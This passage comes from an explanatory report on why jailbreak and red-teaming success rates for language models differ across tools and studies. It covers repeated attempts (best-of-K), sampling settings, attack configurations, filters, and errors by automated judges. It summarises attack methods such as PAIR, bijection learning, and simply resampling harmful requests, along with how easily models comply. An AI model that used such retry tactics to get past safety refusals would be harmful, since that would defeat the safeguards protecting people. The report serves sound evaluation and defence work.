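The same reasoning can justify adaptive attacks. If a test estimates the chance that a particular kind of attacker reaches a given goal within 20 messages, two targets can face entirely different conversations and still take the same test, provided the attacking model, goals, budget and success criteria match. Adaptive attacks are often more realistic than a fixed list, because real attackers adapt too. The comparison is no longer valid when the goals come from the application. A human-resources chatbot that protects salary records and a recipe chatbot with nothing to protect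 cannot face the same goals, so a 95% pass rate for each is not evidence that they are equally secure.

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise between fixed and adaptive probes. They ran existing jailbreak methods on four small open-weight models and kept the prompts that worked on the most models. Every new target gets the same prompts, and the team can rebuild the set when it becomes too familiar. The prompts transferred well to 13 other models, and the researchers found no evidence of significant bias in the benchmarks. However, the method still measures resistance to attacks developed on other models, which may be weaker than attacks aimed at the target itself. Each rebuilt set is also a new test, so scores from before and after an update need some further link to be comparable.

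### Different libraries as an advantage

Differences between libraries are still useful for finding flaws, and Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison.

The best library for discovery may have a lower ASR. The set from Zhang and colleagues with the highest ASR, 81.8%, got at least one harmful reply for an average of 67% of the 200 goals. Their set with an ASR of 73.3% did so for 85%, because they chose prompts for every goal instead of taking the most successful ones. A developer looking for weaknesses would learn more from the second set, although its lower ASR makes the models look safer.

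It therefore makes sense to use two dissimilar tools, as long as the team reads the failures and doesn't average the percentages. If every tool used the same probe library, their rates would be easier to compare, but the tools would all miss the same flaws, and developers could train against a single set of probes.

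## How do repeated attempts and settings change the rate?

Two teams can run the same probes against the same model and report very different pass rates because one team tries each attack more times. The target's settings also affect the rate. A model that usually refuses a request may comply when its words are sampled more randomly, or when it runs without its usual filter.

### Counting one attempt or many

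Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

Best-of-K success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A best-of-K rate counts a goal as reached if any of K attempts succeeds. For an attack that works 1% of the time:

| Attempts (K) | Best-of-K success |
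|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98.0% |

The attack and the model are the same in every row. Only the counting rule changes.

A tool's stored results may allow the pass rate to be counted by reply or by prompt. An earlier example had 50 prompts, ten replies to each and 50 successful attacks, so the pass rate by reply is 90%. Counting by prompt, where a prompt passes only if none of its ten replies is a successful attack, the rate is still 90% if all the successes came from five prompts, but 0% if every prompt succeeded once.

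Many attacks also stop at the first success, which distorts a rate per attempt. Suppose an attack always reaches one of two goals and never the other. Ten attempts at each goal produce 10 successes out of 20, or 50%. A tool that stops at the first success records one success out of 11 attempts, or 9%. The best-of-ten rate is 50% in both cases. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends publishing K along with the median and 95th percentile of attempts to success and the cost per success.

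### 392 replies against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison of this kind in an older study of Meta's Llama 2 13B. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

The new attack collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply and passed it to the judge. The established attack got only one reply per request. As the table shows, an attack that succeeds on 1% of single attempts can succeed 98% of the time when given 392. The two attacks' success rates therefore don't show which method is better, because they estimate different quantities, as in the clinical-trial example. The established attack had generated 500 candidate prompts for each request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest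 that a fairer test would have given it a best-of-392 score too.

They also tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. They put each of the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%.

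The 83% is poor evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 7B was, let alone any current model. Many of the 160 questions were harmless, and with 50 replies, the judge had 50 chances to wrongly flag one as harmful. The original study also used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. But the 83% is a good reason to ask whether a sophisticated attack with 50 tries does better than asking the plain question 50 times.

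### Why a best-of-K rate cannot simply be converted back

It is tempting to undo the formula. If a report gives a best-of-K rate, Promptfoo notes that the success rate per attempt is approximately:

p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K)

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that every one has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across a whole set of goals. Here are three invented targets with the same one-attempt rate:

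| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every goal | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 0 for half the goals, 0.2 for the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 for a tenth of the goals, 0 for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Converting the second target's 45% back gives 5.7% per attempt instead of 10%, and the third target's rate converts to about 1%. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, the formula underestimates the one-attempt rate, because the extra attempts add no successes on goals that have already been reached or never will be.

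The error can be very large with real data. Converting the 0.89 from the Llama 2 study gives a success rate of 0.6% per attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 of that study's harmful requests to Llama 2 models, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings. The two runs are not identical, but a gap of more than thirtyfold is far too large for their differences to explain.

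A higher K can also change which target looks safer. If a fourth target had a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal, it would look safer than the third target on one attempt, with an attack success rate of 5% against 10%, but less safe on ten attempts, with 40% against 10%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal like this between two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One attack was weaker on a single attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the other attack.

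Their paper offers a better way to move between values of K. Instead of assuming one p for all goals, it assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When the number of attempts is large, the share of goals still unreached then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). If a team has measured the rate for n attempts, it can predict the rate for a larger number N:

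ASR for N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR for n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose 100 attempts reach 80% of the goals and α is 0.3. Multiplying the attempts by ten then halves the unreached share, from 20% to 10%, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 90%. If all goals had the same p, the unreached share would fall to almost nothing.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the 1,000-attempt rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates each goal's p separately and applies the best-of-K formula to it, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. Some of these goals would have a success within 1,000 attempts.

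The Beta curve, by contrast, implies that an attack will achieve every goal given enough attempts, so in principle it would overestimate the risk for a target like the second one in the table. Fitting the curve also requires the number of successes for each goal, which a published percentage does not include. The fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of goals.

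### Whether the same attack works again

A stricter rule counts an attack only if it succeeds on all K attempts, which happens with probability p^K. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 35% success rate if all ten attempts must succeed, and practically 100% under best-of-ten, where only one must.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, applied the stricter rule to four published attacks. They used five open-weight targets with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges, and five runs of each attack. They report in their summary that success rates drop by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to succeed more than once. In their detailed results, the drop between one check and ten is 12 to 24 points. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

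The instability came from the judge, so it isn't evidence that jailbreaks are unreliable. Setting the judge to give the same verdict every time it saw the same reply eliminated the drop completely. If the targets' replies had caused the drop, some of it would have remained.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper mentions a set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. Ten seems more likely, since nearly all the reported rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 10 prompts and five runs of each.

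*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides better evidence about the targets themselves. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, and a language model sorted the replies into refusals, partial help and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received replies in more than one category. The average was 24.9%, and it fell to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal, which means that much of the variation was between refusal and partial help.

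The judge caused some of the variation between repeated attempts. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of those requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for only one request out of 643.

A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 92.5% of requests. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the model's overall pass rate is off by less than 7.5 points. The problem is greater for anyone who uses one reply to decide whether a particular weakness exists. If a developer tries to fix a flaw, repeats the prompt once and gets a refusal, the refusal may be due to chance.

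The same instability helps an attacker who can repeat a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, or 13%, Larsen recorded full compliance at least once in 20 replies. For half of these, he calculates that an attacker would need two tries or fewer on average. The two-try figure excludes combinations that never produced full compliance, so it doesn't describe the models as a whole.

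Monteuuis and colleagues argue that published success rates are inflated because they include attacks that work only sometimes. This objection is fair for someone who wants a reliable attack, but it offers a developer little reassurance, because a reply with dangerous instructions is just as dangerous even if the next attempt would have failed.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At 0, the model picks the most likely word, and higher values increase the chance of unlikely words.

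Temperature can change a best-of-K rate without changing the one-attempt rate. In the Llama 2 experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At low temperature, most requests worked either nearly always or almost never, so repetition added little. At higher temperatures, many of the requests that had worked did so less often, but more of the others gained a small chance of working, and 49 attempts were enough to produce a success.

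A model with no randomness might fail on the same fifth of the requests every time, which gives a failure rate of 20% for any K. If the model instead had a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, one attempt per request would still give 20%, but with 49 attempts it would fail at least once on nearly all the requests.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee a repeatable test. When Larsen sent each request five times at that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies to 73.4% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. He attributes the variation mainly to small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. Monteuuis and colleagues found similar variation in commercial models when they sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each. Replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

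### Choosing one configuration of an attack

Attacks have settings too, such as the number of rounds or the template they start from. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should stop publishing a rate for only one configuration. They ran two types of attack on small open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests and either 9 or 36 configurations:

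| Attack and target | Best configuration | Average | At least one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

Bijection learning succeeds against Mistral-7B for 16%, 81% or 100% of requests, depending on which column a report quotes. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to publish all three figures, along with the gap between the best configuration and the average, divided by the best. Here that is (81 − 16) ÷ 81, or about 0.8, where 0 would mean that every configuration worked equally well.

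An attacker can try several configurations, and different ones can succeed on different requests. A defender who looks only at the configuration with the highest success rate would therefore miss the requests on which only other configurations succeed.

The reply is right about the attacker, but the last column is also a best-of-K rate. In their longest version, PAIR's three templates succeeded against Mistral-7B on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. Three independent tries at those rates would together succeed on 93% of requests, and the three templates together succeeded on 88%. The gain could therefore come simply from trying three times. To show that variety matters, the study would have needed to compare the three templates with three tries of the best one. The argument for publishing the full range of results holds either way.

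### System prompts and filters

A system prompt can also change the result, and a tool that tests a bare model through its API leaves out the system prompt that customers will use. Larsen's tests, for example, used no system prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal cite an earlier study, *Bag of Tricks*, in which the system prompt, chat format and attack budget all materially affected success rates.

Filters can change the rate even more. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks against a full system that checks both the user's input and the model's output. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter, and the paper concludes that earlier studies of models alone may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

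The "at least one filter" standard favours the defender, however, because it is a form of best-of-K counting, and a real product may run only one of those filters. Running all of them would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests, and Xin and colleagues find that the balance between the two needs improvement.

A filter can also change how quickly risk grows with repetition. If it returns the same result for the same text, resending a blocked prompt never works, however random the model is. A tool that only repeats stored prompts would then find almost no difference between one attempt and fifty, while a tool that rewrites its prompts might find a large difference.

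### How many attempts to count

The tools have no common default for repeated attempts. garak generates ten replies per prompt and counts each one separately in its main score, so that score is not a best-of-ten rate. promptfoo lets the user set the number of attempts, and its published example allows 25 per goal. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, garak's main score would be a 99% pass rate, and promptfoo's best-of-25 pass rate would be 78%.

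PyRIT's multi-turn attacks have a turn limit instead. Each message builds on the last, so the turns are not independent attempts and the best-of-K formula doesn't apply. The same is true of Giskard's escalating conversations.

Best-of-K is the right measure when an attacker can retry easily and recognise a success. This is true of most public chatbots and APIs, where attackers can automate thousands of attempts in parallel, as Feng and colleagues point out. K should reflect how many attempts the system allows. If a service suspends accounts after five blocked requests and new accounts are hard to get, best-of-five is more informative than best-of-1,000.

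The one-attempt rate is the better measure of risk when an attacker gets a single chance, such as an instruction hidden in an email that an assistant will read once. It is also better for estimating how often ordinary users will receive a harmful reply.

A very high K also makes models look similarly weak. In tests by Feng and colleagues, success rates after 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100% for all 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Rates this high are a useful warning, but they leave little room to tell a stronger model from a weaker one.

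Teams can avoid choosing a single K in advance if they record every attempt. Suppose that a tool makes n attempts at a goal and c of them succeed. Feng and colleagues cite a formula from research on code-writing models that gives the best-of-K rate for any K up to n:

Best-of-K success = 1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n. With two successes in ten attempts, the best-of-five rate for that goal is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or 78%. The rate for the whole run is the average over all goals. A team with ten attempts per goal from one tool and 25 from another could calculate a best-of-ten rate for both, provided neither tool stopped early or adapted its later attempts to earlier replies.

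This requires far more detail than most reports include. Chouldechova and colleagues usually could not correct published comparisons because the original records were not detailed enough, so they ran their own experiments. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends that testers preserve configurations, timestamps, system identifiers, outputs and scoring records, and let authorised auditors inspect them.

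## How much of the difference comes from the judge, and can it be corrected?

A team that has saved its target's replies can rescore them with another judge without sending new prompts. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on the same 596 hand-labelled replies, about 45% of which were harmful. The judges' verdicts correspond to attack success rates (ASRs) of 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%.

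Judges miss some successful attacks and count some failed ones as successes. A team that knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. The estimate is less precise than the reported rate, and it can be badly wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one target than on another.

### How the judge's errors change the rate

Let α be the true success probability, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds under the tester's own definition of success. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. A reported success is either a real one that the judge caught or a failure that it misread, so Chouldechova and colleagues write:

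Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems are equally weak, with α at 0.5 for both. Promptfoo prints the error rates behind the example, and with 1,000 attacks on each system they give:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 380 | 450 |
| Failures it counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |
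| Correct verdicts | 80% | 80% |

A buyer would see pass rates of 54% for system A and 40% for system B, even though the two are equally safe. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% on both systems. The judge mostly misses successful attacks on system A and mostly raises false alarms on system B.

The same judge can also overstate one target's ASR and understate another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel out when α equals FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR). With system A's error rates, the judge overstates the ASR of any target whose true ASR is below 0.4 and understates it for any target above 0.4. False positives therefore inflate the ASR of very safe targets most. A target that resisted every attack would still get an ASR of 16% with the first pair of error rates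 and 30% with the second.

### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of α:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60. Both equal 0.5, which is the right answer.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper and applies it to language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the TPR must be higher than the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about α.

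The formula can also give impossible answers. Using the error rates from the human check of the MLCommons judge to correct the benchmark's average rate under attack gives a "true" rate of −42%. A result so far below zero means that the error rates don't apply to the replies being corrected, so rounding it up to zero would be a mistake.

### What the correction costs

Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies the random error in the ASR. In the example, the standard error grows by 1 ÷ 0.60, or 1.67 times. The TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a limited number of hand-labelled replies, which adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources, with n for the number of scored attacks, m₁ for the labelled real successes and m₀ for the labelled real failures:

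Variance of α = [ASR(1 − ASR) ÷ n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

For system A and 1,000 attacks, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|
| Reported ASR of 46%, uncorrected | ±3.1 points |
| Corrected, with TPR and FPR known exactly | ±5.1 points |
| Corrected, with 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures | ±10.5 points |
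| The same 200 labels, with unlimited attacks | ±9.2 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error, but that margin is centered on the wrong value. Running more attacks barely narrows the corrected estimate's margin, because most of its uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

The team could also ignore the judge, label 200 replies picked at random from the run and report the share that were harmful. The margin would then be ±6.9 points, which is narrower than the corrected estimate's. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to beat this method. If the judge is equally accurate on real successes and real failures, and the team has plenty of labels and unlimited attacks, the judge needs to be right about 85% of the time when α is 50% and about 93% when α is 10%.

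In one test of seven language models as judges, none was accurate enough on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge could still save work if one set of labels were reused for many runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing labels assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

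How much the correction increases the standard error also depends on the kind of judge. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared GPT-4 and a keyword rule on 100 hand-labelled replies. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful replies, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones and the keyword rule 53.2%. For a target with a true ASR of 10%, the measured ASR would be about 13% with GPT-4 and about 57% with the keyword rule. The formula could correct both rates, but it would multiply the standard error by 1.2 for GPT-4 and by 3.0 for the keyword rule.

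### Correcting with labels from the same run

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, skips the TPR and FPR. A team labels a random sample of the run, measures how far the judge's rate on that sample is from the human rate, and adds the difference to the judge's rate for the whole run:

α ≈ judge's rate on the run + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the sample)

If people count 50% successes in a sample from system A and the judge counts 46% in the same sample, the team adds four points to the reported 46% and gets 50%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels a weight, which the team chooses to reduce the variance. When the weight is 0, the estimate depends only on the human labels. A poor judge therefore does less damage to this estimate than to the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes as unstable when TPR and FPR are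 close.

Prediction-powered inference is reliable only when the labelled sample resembles the run. Suppose the labels come from an older run in which only 20% of attacks truly succeeded. With the same TPR and FPR, the judge would have reported 28% on that run, so the team would subtract eight points from system A's reported rate and estimate 38%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 50%, because a judge's TPR and FPR need not change when successes become rarer. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where their estimator was the only one of five that stayed unbiased when the labelled set had a different success rate.

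That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change as well. Prediction-powered inference seems the better choice when the labels are drawn at random from the run itself. The Rogan–Gladen formula suits labels from elsewhere, provided someone has checked that the error rates apply to this run.

Researchers have applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to some language-model judges, though not to safety judges. Lee and colleagues estimated how often users preferred each of six chatbots, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the data. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers, which a language model had classified as similar or dissimilar. In the labelled sample, the model had recognised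 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The sample contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for those pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

### How accurate are safety judges?

Researchers already knew in 2024 that keyword rules were poor judges. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a rule-based judge reached only 56% agreement on a set of 200 jailbreak prompts and replies. The same year, *StrongREJECT* (Souly, Lu and colleagues) introduced an automatic grader. As Gao recounts, the paper showed that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning the target didn't refuse but its reply had little real content.

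Gao's own study tested one classifier trained for the task and three small language models with a short set of instructions. The 596 replies came from a set that the makers of HarmBench had built to validate their classifier, and the majority of three human labels counted as the truth. Gao publishes precision (the share of flagged replies that are really harmful) and recall, which is another name for the TPR. The other columns follow from those figures:

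| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR it would report | Growth in standard error if corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 1.2 times |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 1.9 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 6 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 19 times |

The last two judges would make almost any target look safe. Correcting their rates is hardly worthwhile, because a few more or fewer flagged replies would move the corrected estimate by many percentage points.

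Gao didn't tune the instructions and accepts that they may explain part of the low TPRs. The three language models are also much smaller than the models companies now use as judges, and the HarmBench classifier had the advantage of being tested on its own validation set. The table therefore shows how badly a carelessly chosen judge can do, and a better model with better instructions could do much better.

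Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But as Gao acknowledges, the method removes false alarms without adding the successes the judge missed. For Phi-3.5-mini it lowers the ASR from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate.

Precision also depends on the target. If only 5% of a target's replies were harmful, the HarmBench classifier, with the same TPR and FPR, would flag about 20% of them as harmful. Its precision would be about 24%, and a team that multiplied that 20% rate by Gao's 83.5% precision would get 17%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5%.

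In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe tested the judges in garak, a red-teaming tool. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against GPT-5-mini, Cohere's Command A and Mistral Small, and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply with garak 0.13.2's default judge and again with Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

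To find out which verdicts were right, the team compared them with those of a third judge, GPT-5.2. In the 22 categories, garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 89%. GPT-5.2 matched 93% of 200 labels by the paper's first author, so it is a reasonable reference, but it can be wrong. Because it is also a language model, it may share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes.

Agreement varied widely around the 72% average. On malware requests, garak's judge agreed with the reference only 21% of the time, compared with 95% for Grok-4.1. On misleading claims, it agreed 2% of the time. Random errors could not produce a figure that low, so the judge and the reference were probably using nearly opposite definitions of success. On controversial topics, no judge did better than 62.5%, and Erez and colleagues suggest that low scores for both kinds of judge may mean that the success criterion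 itself is ambiguous.

### When the errors depend on the target and the attack

A single TPR and FPR would be enough to correct for a judge's errors if its error rates were the same for every model and attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,642 hand-labelled replies from four open-weight models to HarmBench requests, made either directly or through one of four attacks. It then compared four safety judges on 2,746 of those replies, half of them harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack.

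Many of the judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. When the researchers made the harmful requests directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of replies from Gemma 3 27B. The same classifier scored 90% in Gao's study.

Much of that drop probably comes from how the researchers chose the replies. To save labelling time, they kept only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. Every harmless reply in the set was therefore one that this judge had misclassified, and plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, were mostly missing. The study is strong evidence that judges do poorly on difficult replies, but it doesn't show that their accuracy is close to chance over a whole run. It also can't show how many harmful replies the StrongREJECT judge missed.

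Using several judges didn't solve the problem. When the other judges were all wrong about a reply, the remaining one was much more likely to be wrong too. Erez and colleagues also found that a majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three.

Chouldechova and colleagues collect further cases from earlier research. A rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook the distinctive safe replies of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful answers, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some attacks confuse the target so much that it makes things up, and common judges count the result as a successful attack. Language models also tend to favour their own text, so a judge from the same family as one of the targets might be biased.

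Attacks that make many attempts are especially sensitive to false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, a safe target has a best-of-25 ASR of 72%. Using 5% in the Rogan–Gladen formula would not correct that figure, because 5% is the error rate for a single reply, not for a set of 25. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported ASR relied on repeated sampling, and it had the lowest ASR after they adjusted for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

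Erez and colleagues are more optimistic about differences between targets. They say the judge's uncertainty depends mainly on the type of attack, because each attack's error bars have the same width for all three targets. But they appear to have calculated one agreement rate per attack and used it for every target, which would make the widths the same however much the judge's accuracy varied between targets.

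### What garak publishes about its judges

The file of test results for garak's judges contains some of the figures needed for a correction. "Hit recall" is the TPR. "Pass recall" is the share of harmless replies that the judge lets through, so the FPR is one minus pass recall.

garak ranks the judges by a different number, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

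A score above 0.8 counts as excellent, and a score of 0.2 or less as critical. When there are at least 50 labelled replies, garak also calculates a confidence interval by resampling them 10,000 times.

F1 is useful for picking a judge but can't be used to correct a pass rate, because it treats precision and recall alike. Suppose one judge has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. Both have an F1 of 0.72, which garak rates as good. If 40% of the labelled replies are harmful, the first judge would produce an ASR of 27% and the second 60%.

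The labels come partly from people and partly from groups of language models. If those models make the same mistakes as the judge, the judge's scores will be too high. F1 may also mean little for judges that search for one fixed string, according to garak. The file leaves out judges that the developers have not yet tested, and for those judges garak calculates the confidence interval for the ASR as if the judge were perfect. A narrow interval in a garak report may therefore mean only that nobody has measured the judge's errors.

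Even a well-tested judge's error rates are measured on the developers' labelled replies, not on those of a particular customer's chatbot. The developers' replies are a good way to spot judges that are too weak to use, but a team that wants to correct its own pass rate still needs labelled replies from its own chatbot.

### Rescoring every tool's replies with one judge

If the tools' judges disagree, a team could save the replies from every tool and score them all with the same judge and cut-off. This would remove differences in how the tools define a successful attack. The bedtime story without a product key, for example, would get the same verdict whichever tool's prompt produced it.

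The common judge needs a description of each probe's goal. Some of garak's probes, for example, test whether the target will decode hidden text, and success on these has little to do with whether the reply sounds harmful. Even GPT-5.2, the reference judge in the study by Erez and colleagues, sometimes counted a partial decoding as a success when the human labeller did not.

In their experiment, replacing garak's judges with Grok-4.1 in all 22 categories raised agreement with the reference from 72% to 89.3% and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only 17 of them raised agreement to 89.9%, because garak's own rules were better in a few categories. In the test of whether the target repeats its training data, for example, garak's rule agreed with the reference 88% of the time and Grok-4.1 79%. Using a common definition of success matters more than using the same software to judge every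 probe.

Using the same judge for every tool still does not guarantee comparable rates. If systems A and B in the first example were two tools testing the same model, the judge would report 46% for one and 60% for the other, although half of each tool's attacks had truly succeeded. This could happen if one tool sends short stored prompts and the other holds long conversations whose outcome is harder to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method.

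That requires many labels. Four tools and four targets make 16 combinations, so 200 labels for each would total 3,200. The 6,642 labels in the study by Schwinn and colleagues covered 20 combinations of model and attack, with at least 105 for each. A team with a smaller budget could label fewer combinations and compare only those.

People must also label some replies that the judge passed, because otherwise the harmful ones it missed won't be counted. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies, and people check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find 40 harmful replies in the first group and one in the second. That implies about 80 harmful replies among the 100 flagged and 18 among the 900 unflagged, so the true ASR is about 9.8% and the TPR is 80 ÷ 98, or 82%. Dividing 40 by 41 would give a TPR of 98%, which is too high because people checked half of the flagged replies but only 50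 of the 900 unflagged ones. A single label can also change the estimate considerably. If people had found a second harmful reply among the 50 unflagged ones, the estimated ASR would be 11.6%.

Lee and colleagues show how to divide labels between failed and successful attacks when estimating a judge's TPR and FPR. For a fairly accurate judge that reports an ASR of 10% and makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the best mix is about nine real failures for each real success. Failures need more labels because false positives affect the result far more than false negatives when most attacks fail.

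Rescoring also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap between two tools comes from their judges. If two tools report ASRs of 50% and 20% on the same model, and the corrected rates with a common judge are 40% and 25%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, so the judges account for half of it. Nobody appears to have done this across several current tools. The 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues suggests that the gap left after correcting for judges can be large, since garak's jailbreak ASR for GPT-4o stayed at least 20 points above PyRIT's and Giskard's even after the most generous allowance for the judges' errors.

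The remaining difference comes from the probes and the number of attempts, so correcting the judge does not remove it. Even with a perfect judge, the same model would get different pass rates on an easy probe library and a hard one, or with one attempt and with 25.

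## Can a set of reference models provide a common yardstick?

A pass rate of 45% is about average if other models average 44% on the same probes. A team can put a pass rate in context by running a fixed set of reference models through the same tool and reporting how far the new target scores above or below their average. This adjusts for much of the probes' difficulty without measuring it directly.

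### How garak compares a target with other models

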